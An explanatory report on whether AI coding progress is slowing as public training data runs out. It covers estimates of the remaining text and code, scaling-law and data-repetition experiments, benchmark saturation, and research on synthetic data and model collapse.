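# Are AI coding gains slowing as training data runs short? Telling a plateau from a pause

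## What a plateau, a pause and a data shortage would each mean

Large language models are programs that learn from examples to produce text, including source code. Their developers train them on very large collections of public writing and code, most of it from the web. People produce a limited amount of this material, so some observers expect good training data to run short and the models' gains in programming to fade as it does.

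Claims that AI progress is slowing date back to at least 2024, when Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* relayed press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were meeting diminishing returns and had nearly run out of human-written data. Others made similar claims in 2025. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, known as AI100, holds that scaling (improving models by enlarging them and giving them more data and computing power) is hitting limits.

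As of December 2026, broad measures of AI capability show continued or faster progress, while scores on several well-known coding tests have leveled off near the highest possible. There is no visible general plateau in AI programming ability. A data shortage may still be coming, but it would not necessarily cause a plateau.

### From public code to a working model

A model reads and writes in tokens, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) estimates at roughly three quarters of a word each on average. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, the first stage of training, it predicts each token in an enormous body of text and code from the tokens before it. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. Researchers track the average prediction error,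 or loss, and fit scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error or score to the data, parameters or computation used. A pass is one complete use of a dataset, and the data stock is the total number of usable tokens of human-written public text or code.

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for one coding model. The developers gathered code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. About 600 billion tokens of it came as repositories, or complete project folders, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. The developers also used an earlier Qwen model to rewrite web pages of uneven quality into cleaner text. Training text or code that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data.

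Many developers now add a late round of next-token prediction on long, code-heavy documents, called midtraining or continued pre-training. For questions about data, it belongs with pre-training because it draws on the same public code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) took the largest share of its material from pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a project. The team could make between 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens from 12.1 million pull requests, depending on how much surrounding code they attached to each one. Any estimate of how much code is available therefore depends partly on how the code is assembled into training documents.

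Post-training covers all training after that. Developers usually begin with worked examples for the model to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning on code, in which the model attempts programming tasks and earns a reward when automatic tests pass. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, describes one version. For each problem, the model makes several separate attempts as an agent, using software tools in a loop to read files, edit them and run commands. Cursor scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to favour what the better ones did. It never trains on the same problem twice. This stage therefore depends on the supply of tasks that can be graded reliably, rather than on the amount of unused text.

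### What a coding score measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. People usually compare these models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks graded by a fixed method. SWE-bench is perhaps the best-known benchmark for coding. Each task gives the model a software project and a description of a real issue from GitHub, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains. The model must write a patch, a change to the code that resolves the issue. A grading program applies the patch and runs tests, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified is a subset whose issues people have checked.

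Some tests reject correct code, so even a perfect model would fail those tasks. The highest score a perfect model could expect, given a benchmark's faulty tasks and tests, is called its noise ceiling, and it may be well below 100%. Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data, raises scores by letting the model answer from memory. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding that frontier models could reproduce the reference patches from memory.

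### Four claims between scarce data and a plateau

The plateau argument is a chain:

1. Developers use up the good public text and code.
2. Pre-training then improves models more slowly.
3. Nothing else makes up for the lost improvement.
4. Ability in programming therefore levels off.

*The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026) states that high-quality human data is finite, that conventional pre-training brings smaller gains, and that heavier use of synthetic data may make models worse. It cites other work for these points and measures none of them itself. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* makes a stronger claim about synthetic data, that models trained on AI-generated content degrade until they produce gibberish. If that were true of all synthetic data, developers would lose one obvious way around a shortage of human data.

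Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. Developers may exhaust the public stock of training data, and for text, most estimates put that around the end of this decade. Progress from pre-training could still continue at the same pace if developers make more passes over the same data, select it better or arrange it more usefully.

If pre-training does slow down, post-training could take over, and to some extent it already has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Existing code can also be reused. *CodeMidas* (2026) turned existing codebases into 5,545 practice tasks, and training on them improved MiMo-V2.5 on five outside benchmarks. Singhal and colleagues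 gained less than one point on SWE-bench Verified from 100 billion tokens of natural data alone. Including a small share of agent traces, which are records of models working on tasks, raised the score by a further 3.0 points. This suggests that synthetic data is not always harmful, at least in small amounts alongside human work.

How well post-training works seems to depend on pre-training, though. Cursor gave three versions of one smaller model different amounts of continued pre-training and then identical reinforcement learning, and the versions with lower loss went on to earn more reward. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tested ten models before post-training, and the results ranked them in much the same order as their SWE-bench Verified scores did afterwards. Both samples are small, but the results suggest that weaker pre-training would lead to a weaker finished model, and that reinforcement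 learning would start from a worse position just when more depended on it.

The final claim can fail even if the other three are true, because a model that improves more slowly can still become more reliable, and small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If a task has 100 steps, errors are independent and any error causes failure, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in about 37% of attempts. At 99.5%, it succeeds in about 61%. Loss could therefore fall by smaller and smaller amounts while the model completes many more of the tasks programmers care about. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data bottlenecks will slow very fast progress in AI as a whole but won't prevent it.

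A plateau would not prove a data shortage either. AI programming ability could level off for lack of money, chips or electricity, all of which Kebande counts among the obstacles, even with plenty of unused code left to train on.

### Four readings of a flat line

A plateau is a lasting levelling-off, where more investment brings little further gain. A pause is a temporary stretch of little or no gain, after which progress resumes at roughly its earlier pace. In a slowdown, gains continue but at a permanently lower rate. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) likewise treats "progress stalls" and "progress slows" as separate scenarios. These terms all describe models, while saturation describes a benchmark whose best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes strong models from one another.

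On an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, the best scores by any model, measured every six months, are 22, 39, 55, 69, 76, 77 and 77. Any of the four conditions could have produced the flat stretch in the last three scores. The table adds invented later scores and scores on a second, harder benchmark.

| Reading | Same benchmark, next three scores | Harder benchmark, during the flat stretch | Harder benchmark, next three scores |
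|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 77, 78, 77 | 30, 31, 31 | 31, 32, 31 |
| Pause | 80, 90, 95 | 30, 31, 31 | 36, 51, 66 |
| Slowdown | 78, 79, 80 | 30, 32, 34 | 36, 38, 40 |
| Saturation | 77, 78, 77 | 30, 46, 61 | 74, 84, 90 |

On the original benchmark, a plateau and saturation look the same however long anyone waits, but the harder benchmark distinguishes them immediately. It can't distinguish a plateau from a pause, because scores stay flat on every benchmark in both cases until the pause ends. Telling those two apart requires either waiting or good knowledge of what caused the stall. A slowdown is hard to detect because the gains are small. With 500 tasks, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a real gain of one point every six months would take years to distinguish from chance variation. These conditions can also overlap, and a benchmark may well saturate during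 a slowdown.

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, while a measured capability does not go out of date in the same way. This favours patience before declaring a plateau, because one clearly better model can refute the claim, while a run of flat scores can only make it more likely.

Real scores show the same patterns. In February 2026 Stanford HAI found the leading models bunched between about 70% and 77% on SWE-bench Verified. Over the preceding year the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on longer jobs done by typing commands into a computer, had climbed from 20% to 77.3%. Something similar can happen while developers train a single model. As Singhal and colleagues raised the amount of midtraining from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, their smaller model scored 64.1, 64.3, 63.5 and 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified.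 On a version with several programming languages, it scored 57.4, 59.7, 62.0 and 62.8. Other models score well above 64% on SWE-bench Verified, so the model had not reached the benchmark's ceiling, but more midtraining had mostly stopped helping it with those tasks.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark stagnated if the best models are statistically indistinguishable but remain below the ceiling. A new training method may revive it. A benchmark is saturated only if scores also approach the ceiling. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute an index S = exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation on this index.

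That count needs care because the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A high value alone therefore cannot distinguish a saturated benchmark from a stagnated one. The index also depends heavily on an assumption about noise, since Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n. If the five best models on the invented benchmark range from 73% to 77%, S is 0.91, which they would label "very high". With all 500 tasks counted, S drops to 0.12, or "low". When they checked this assumption, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is the safer result to use.

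### Which evidence bears on which claim

Counts of the remaining public text and code help show whether developers are about to run out. Experiments that limit the training data, or repeat it over several passes, show how much a shortage harms pre-training. Experiments with synthetic data and with reinforcement learning on code test whether either can make up for the shortage.

Benchmark scores, unlike any of the above, measure how well frontier models program. When scores go flat, however, saturation is always a possible explanation. Two other measures avoid part of that problem. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It has no fixed maximum, but measuring longer horizons requires longer test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, places models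 on a single scale estimated from many benchmarks, so harder tests can take over as models approach the maximum score on easier ones.

Curve fits come after these measures because they use the same scores. They can show how many more readings it would take to distinguish a levelling-off from noise. Results from real software work are a check on all the test-based measures, since a model may improve on tests without improving as much on the job. Past forecasts give a base rate for how often earlier claims of a plateau turned out to describe a pause or a saturated benchmark.

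## Counts of the public text and code that remain

The best-known count of the data stock comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made a first estimate in *Will we run out of data?* and replaced it in 2024 with a much larger one. They compare the stock of text with the amount developers use in their largest training runs, and estimate the year in which a single run would need all of it.

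### From web pages to usable tokens

Nobody has a full list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the size of Google's search index. They took 100 words, some common and some rare, and measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb, a cleaned sample of the web. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appeared on one page in a thousand and Google reported 250 million results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied, with a median of 250 billion pages.

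The estimate of tokens per page is the average amount of plain text on a page in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, divided by the average length of a token. The total is then adjusted for poor-quality text and for training on the same text more than once.

| Quantity | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
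| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |
| Raw tokens | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough to train on | not given | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeated passes | not given | 3 to 5 times |

The central values for number of pages, text per page and token length give about 440 trillion tokens. The 510 trillion figure comes from a simulation that draws each value from its range.

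Villalobos and colleagues based their allowance for quality on two experiments. The RefinedWeb team filtered out about 30% of its web data, and models trained on the rest did better than models trained on hand-picked collections. Another team got its best results after discarding half of a set it had already filtered, which left about a tenth of the original. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after duplicates are removed, without much loss. This range is more an informed judgement than a measurement, and its fourfold spread carries over to their final figure.

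If 20% of the 510 trillion raw tokens are usable and repeated passes multiply their value by four, about 100 trillion usable tokens are worth about 400 trillion. Both the 20% share and the fourfold gain are near the middle of their ranges. Epoch AI's summary gives 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Most of that total comes from repetition, and the distinct text amounts to perhaps 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

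### The year one training run would need everything

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways. First, they extrapolated from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, whose training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, starting from the roughly 10 trillion tokens in the largest sets of the time. Second, they calculated data needs from a forecast of computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Earlier research on scaling laws found that, for a fixed C, around 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6).

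Weighting the two projections equally gives a median date of 2028 for reaching the limit of the stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, and the formula gives 408 trillion tokens for that much compute.

The date of full use depends much more on how fast training sets grow than on the exact size of the stock. Google's index could differ from the true searchable web by a factor of two to five. But if training sets grow 2.4 times a year, a stock twice as large would delay full use by only about ten months, and one five times as large by less than two years.

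Developers can also bring the date forward by overtraining, which means using more data than is optimal for a model's size. They have a good reason to do so, since smaller models cost less to run. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(rC/6). Raising r fivefold with the same amount of computing therefore multiplies the data by √5, or about 2.2, which is nearly a year's growth. Epoch AI accordingly moves the date when the stock is fully used from 2028 to 2027 if models are overtrained fivefold. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times the data and would have used up the stock by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold.

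Under the 2022 estimate, high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that roughly half of good training data had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform those sources, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The forecast failed because developers learned to use material it had left out, and the 2028 date could fail for the same reason.

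### What developers have disclosed since

The forecast interval opened in 2026, so the projected growth can now be compared with reported training sets. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Growth of 2.4 times a year would bring that to about 37 trillion in 2025 and 90 trillion in 2026. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, almost exactly the projected amount. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 32 trillion and 33 trillion, little more than a third of the 2026 projection. Even from the lower starting point of 10 trillion tokens, the trend would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026.

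A training set of 33 trillion tokens is about a ninth of the central estimate of the stock, 300 trillion. If the largest sets grew 2.4-fold a year, one run would need 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028, or in late 2031 if they grew 1.5-fold a year. The known figures are evidence against the early end of the interval, but not against the whole interval.

DeepSeek also used a lot of data for the size of its model. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, so it trained on more than 670 tokens per active parameter, over 30 times the supposed optimum. This comparison is rough because the optimum comes from models that use every parameter for every token. The training set stayed well below the trend because the whole run was small. By the formula above, it took about 10²⁵ operations, about 1/5,000 as many as the run that would use up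 the stock.

All this evidence comes from developers who publish their figures. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documents for 41 open releases, models whose parameters anyone can download. Of the 27 whose developers shared little beyond the parameters, 23 came with the size of the training set, only two with an adequate breakdown by language, and none with an adequate breakdown by subject. Outsiders often know how many tokens a developer used but not how many were code, repeats or synthetic data. For closed models they usually lack even the total. OpenAI and Google published no such figure for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of computing power. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V4 was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, so a frontier developer may well have used much more data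 than DeepSeek did.

### How much code there is

There is far less public code than public text. The largest open collection of code is The Stack v2, which draws mainly on Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. *Common Corpus* (2025), a report on a collection of openly licensed training data, gives the size of The Stack v2 as 67.5 terabytes, in more than 600 programming languages. At four bytes a token, that is about 17 trillion tokens, or 3% of the raw text on the searchable web.

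Much public code is duplicated because programmers constantly copy files and whole projects. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the code dataset The Stack v2 at 32.1 terabytes, most likely its size without duplicates. That is about 8 trillion tokens. The survey also reports that removing duplicates cut CodeParrot, a smaller collection of Python code, by about 70%.

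Licences cut the supply much further. Some public code has a permissive licence, which allows reuse on easy terms, but a lot of it has a stricter licence or none. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), another openly licensed collection, includes code from a project with several licences only if all of them are open. *Common Corpus* removed data files and images stored as text, kept only code with permissive licences and then applied quality rules. This left 283 billion tokens, less than 2% of the raw collection.

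Other developers have found somewhat more. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports about 187 billion tokens of filtered code from GitHub and another 220 billion from a permissively licensed collection. The same training set has 4.28 trillion tokens of web text, roughly ten times as much.

Meta used far more code than either, about 17% of the Llama 3.1 training set, or 2.7 trillion tokens. It must have included code that stricter collections leave out, trained on some code repeatedly, or added code from other sources, including code generated by models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mixture of permissively licensed files, web pages that contain code, and synthetic material such as translations between programming languages, code reviews and newly generated tests.

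Code therefore looks closer to its limit than text does. In 2024, Llama 3.1 used the equivalent of a third of the deduplicated Stack v2. If DeepSeek-V4 had the same share of code in its training data, it would have used the equivalent of about 70%. These figures are rough because The Stack v2 is incomplete and out of date. But the 2028 date is for text in general, and a developer who relied only on human-written public code would probably run short sooner.

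### Fewer questions, closed websites and machine-written code

The supply is also changing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, received 986 new questions in September 2026, down from a peak of about 207,000 in March 2014. The decline began years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but sped up afterwards. The questions have also become harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 of them by difficulty and found that the share of basic questions fell from about a third before the release of generative AI to 6.7% three years later.

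This loss is trivial in volume. If a question and its answers run to 1,000 tokens, even the peak month produced only about 200 million tokens. The loss of content may matter more, because these pages link a specific error in a specific tool to a solution that someone has tried. People still ask each other for help elsewhere, though. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in such posts on Reddit, whereas earlier research found a 25% fall on Stack Overflow.

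Many websites now refuse AI developers' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the robots.txt files, which state what crawlers may collect, of about 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. Within about a year, new restrictions covered at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web collection, and at least 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. A robots.txt file is only a request, and it has no effect on copies that developers already hold. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of websites, introduced a firmer barrier in July 2025, when it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Such barriers mostly reduce access to new material, so they slow the growth of the stock more than they shrink it.

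Public code, by contrast, is growing very fast. GitHub counted 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of changes) in the year to September 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*). But models write more and more of this code, and what they write adds nothing to the stock of human work.

Estimates of the machine-written share run from about 5% to more than 40%, largely because they count different things. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million commits, or saved sets of changes. They estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the functions from contributors in the United States and 11.7% of those from China. GitHub counted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 as drafted by agents, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes'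 *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects, while Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, looked at 1,990 recent public pull requests and found visible signs of an agent in 17.8% of them.

Counts of commits that carry an explicit AI label give the lowest figures. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) puts them at roughly 5% of public commits in March 2026. In the packages that other software depends on most, the share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, according to *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026). The label is easy for programmers to leave out and for researchers to miss. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code. The usual method, searching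 for the agent's own account, found 3.3% of them.

Dropping the labelled commits would therefore not leave a developer with only human code. Older code is more likely to be human-written, since Daniotti and colleagues put the AI share in the United States at zero in 2020. But the supply of older code is fixed, and it contains nothing about newer languages and tools. How much the machine-written code matters depends on whether it is worse to learn from, which can't be determined by counting it.

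### Material outside the counts

Most programming happens out of public view. According to GitHub figures reported by the open-source news site It's FOSS, 63% of projects were public in 2025, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones. These figures count contributions, not tokens. No AI developer could collect all the private code, because it belongs to a great many companies and individuals, but a large software company can still train on its own code or sell access to it.

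Licensing can also restore access to sources that crawlers can no longer reach. Reddit changed its prices for automated access in 2023, and by early 2024 it had a licensing deal with Google. For developers who can pay, a closed website may raise costs more than it reduces the available data.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media hold much more text, on the order of a quadrillion tokens each. Training on all of it would delay the point at which developers run out of text by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will do this, because of privacy and legal problems, the low quality of much of the text and its division among rival companies. Paying people to write new text in bulk looks no better, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars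 in wages.

Records of people working with coding agents may be more useful. They can show what a programmer asked for, what the agent tried, which tests failed and what the programmer corrected. The potential volume is large. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year, on all subjects. Much of a coding record is machine-written, and customers may not allow its use, so the usable amount is uncertain. Singhal and colleagues' gains from a small share of agent traces suggest that even small quantities could be valuable.

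Even a perfect count would establish a limit on only one training input, data. In a simple model by Epoch AI, data stays fixed at 300 trillion tokens while developers keep adding parameters. Performance rises by about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would normally bring, then levels off. Better training methods also help. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because newer methods get more out of the same data. How long models keep improving after new text runs out depends on how much they can still learn from repeated or machine-written data, which researchers can find out only by training models on it.

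## Training experiments with limited or machine-written data

Researchers can simulate a data shortage by giving a model a small training set and far more computing power than one pass over it needs. These experiments help test the two middle claims of the plateau argument, that pre-training slows once good public data runs out and that nothing makes up for it. The results so far suggest a shortage would slow pre-training gradually, and developers could recover much of the loss by using more computing power. All of these results come from training runs far smaller than a frontier model's.

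### How loss falls as data grows

The usual baseline is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 after training more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results. No model can get below a loss of E, because the next word in a text is never completely predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra from having too little data. Both shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow.

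Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, or about 12 times as much with the β of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the runs recovered from a published chart. They got a β of 0.37, which lowers the multiple to about 6.5. They attribute the difference to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues projected, the data term halves every two to three years.

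Diminishing returns therefore follow from the law. With β = 0.28, the first twelvefold increase in data removes half of the data term, the second removes a quarter of the original amount, and the third removes an eighth. The law predicted in 2022 that each further twelvefold increase would bring a smaller gain, so smaller gains would suggest a new limit only if losses stayed above the fitted curve.

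The gains still available from fresh text look small when measured as loss. Under the refitted law, the data term falls from about 0.024 at 33 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek-V4's training set, to 0.011 at 300 trillion, the central estimate of the data stock. Under the original law, it falls from 0.058 to 0.031. The loss floor is 1.8 under the refitted law and 1.7 under the original. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the 500 billion tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' largest runs, and it is hard to know what a drop of 0.01 or 0.03 would mean for programming.

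In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models only on code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. They fitted the same formula to the results and got β = 0.30, which means that halving the data term takes about ten times as much code. Loss was still falling steadily at the upper end of this range. A more flexible formula with no floor on the loss fitted the runs slightly better, so fits of this kind can't show whether or where code models would stop improving.

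Code also needs more data per parameter than ordinary text does. Luo and colleagues trained models at three ratios of data to parameters, using the same larger computing budget each time. The loss was lowest, at 0.2538, with 150 tokens per parameter. It was 0.2568 with 20, which is roughly the best ratio for ordinary text, and 0.2585 with 424. They suggest that code repeats the same patterns so often that a model must be trained on a lot of it to encounter new ones.

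At 150 tokens per parameter, a model trained only on code would use up the roughly 8 trillion tokens of the deduplicated Stack v2 in a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-V4's larger model took about four times as many operations. Frontier models also learn from prose, which may ease the shortage. Luo and colleagues found that mixing in some prose improved code models when code was scarce but made them worse when code was plentiful.

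### What a second or a fortieth pass is worth

When new data runs out, the simplest remedy is to reuse old data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on web text, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. In one comparison, they kept model size and total training the same and varied only how much of the text was new. A model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss just 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. In a similar test of smaller models, four passes made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

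To summarise their runs, Muennighoff and colleagues convert repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data, D′:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4. The first few repeats are worth almost as much as fresh data, and each later one is worth less. With 1 trillion distinct tokens, four passes are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, and 40 passes are worth about 15 trillion. More passes can't raise the total above 16.4 trillion.

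The figure for four passes is much more reliable than the one for 40. In the formula, extra passes never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs that extra passes made worse. They note that the formula badly underestimates the final loss of models trained for 44 passes. R* also depends on a second part of the formula, which discounts the parameters of models too large for their data. Without that discount, the fit is somewhat worse and R* drops to 2.9. Four passes are then worth 2.9 trillion tokens, and 40 passes only 3.9 trillion.

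Extra passes do harm when a model overfits, meaning that it memorises its training examples and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. They then tested the advice that each formula gives for 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.)

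Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided some of these problems by measuring the value of repeats directly. They trained models on different amounts of fresh text, then used the results to find how much fresh text would give the same loss as each run with repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is four to five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

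When models were trained on the same 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the amount of text grew along with the size of the model.

For DeepSeek-V4's larger model, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a rough guide of about six passes over the text if N counts all the parameters, or 13 if N counts only those the model uses for each token. Repeating the text that many times could make it worth about three to seven times a single pass. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for three to five times in their count of the data stock, so the newer measurements broadly support them.

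Code may tolerate less repetition than prose. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text lost its value faster when repeated, and Luo and colleagues found code more predictable than prose. Loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte of text higher when a model saw the same portion of text several times in a row than when the same number of repeats was spread out.

Repetition can work even better after pre-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers models trained to imitate long worked solutions. With the same amount of computing, several passes over fewer examples could beat one pass over more examples.

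### Learning more from the same text

Developers can also reduce overfitting itself with weight decay, a standard method that makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cut their overfitting constant P by about 70%.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Extrapolating fitted curves to their limit, they estimate that an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, would do as well as ordinary training on 5.17 times as much data. The best ensemble they built, of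 five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as ordinary training on 3.75 times as much.

The ordinary training in this comparison already used the best number of passes, so the gain is in addition to any from repetition. If a fivefold gain carried over to frontier models, it would make up for nearly two years of growth in training sets. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues avoided most of that by training one small model on the original data plus text that an ensemble of eight had generated. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size.

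Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it comes from better training settings. The 73-billion-token run kept its original settings, whereas the 4-billion-token run's average rose from 30.6% to 34.5% just from updating the parameters after fewer examples at a time.

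Diffusion language models, unlike ordinary ones, learn to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they reach lower loss than ordinary models when data is scarce and computing is plentiful. In its tests, ordinary models soon began to overfit, while diffusion models kept improving.

Later comparisons suggest that ordinary models mainly lacked protection against overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models can match them with similar techniques. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60 and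 an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. Those last two results are roughly level, because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit and the model's true loss may be lower.

Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage along with a copy that had some tokens hidden, and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct data. They repeated the experiment on 100 million tokens, mostly code, from The Stack v2. Loss fell by 0.008 to 0.020 at all five model sizes, even though they had tuned the settings only on web text. This is direct evidence that such methods carry over to code, though the gain is small and each training step takes more computing.

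### When models learn from their own output

Synthetic data could in principle provide far more text than people write. Georgetown Law warns that models trained on AI-generated content end up producing gibberish, which is an extreme form of model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated model collapse with a 125-million-parameter model. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, then had it write a replacement set. They trained the next model on that replacement, had it write another, and so on. Later models predicted the real articles less well and made errors that the first model would not have made.

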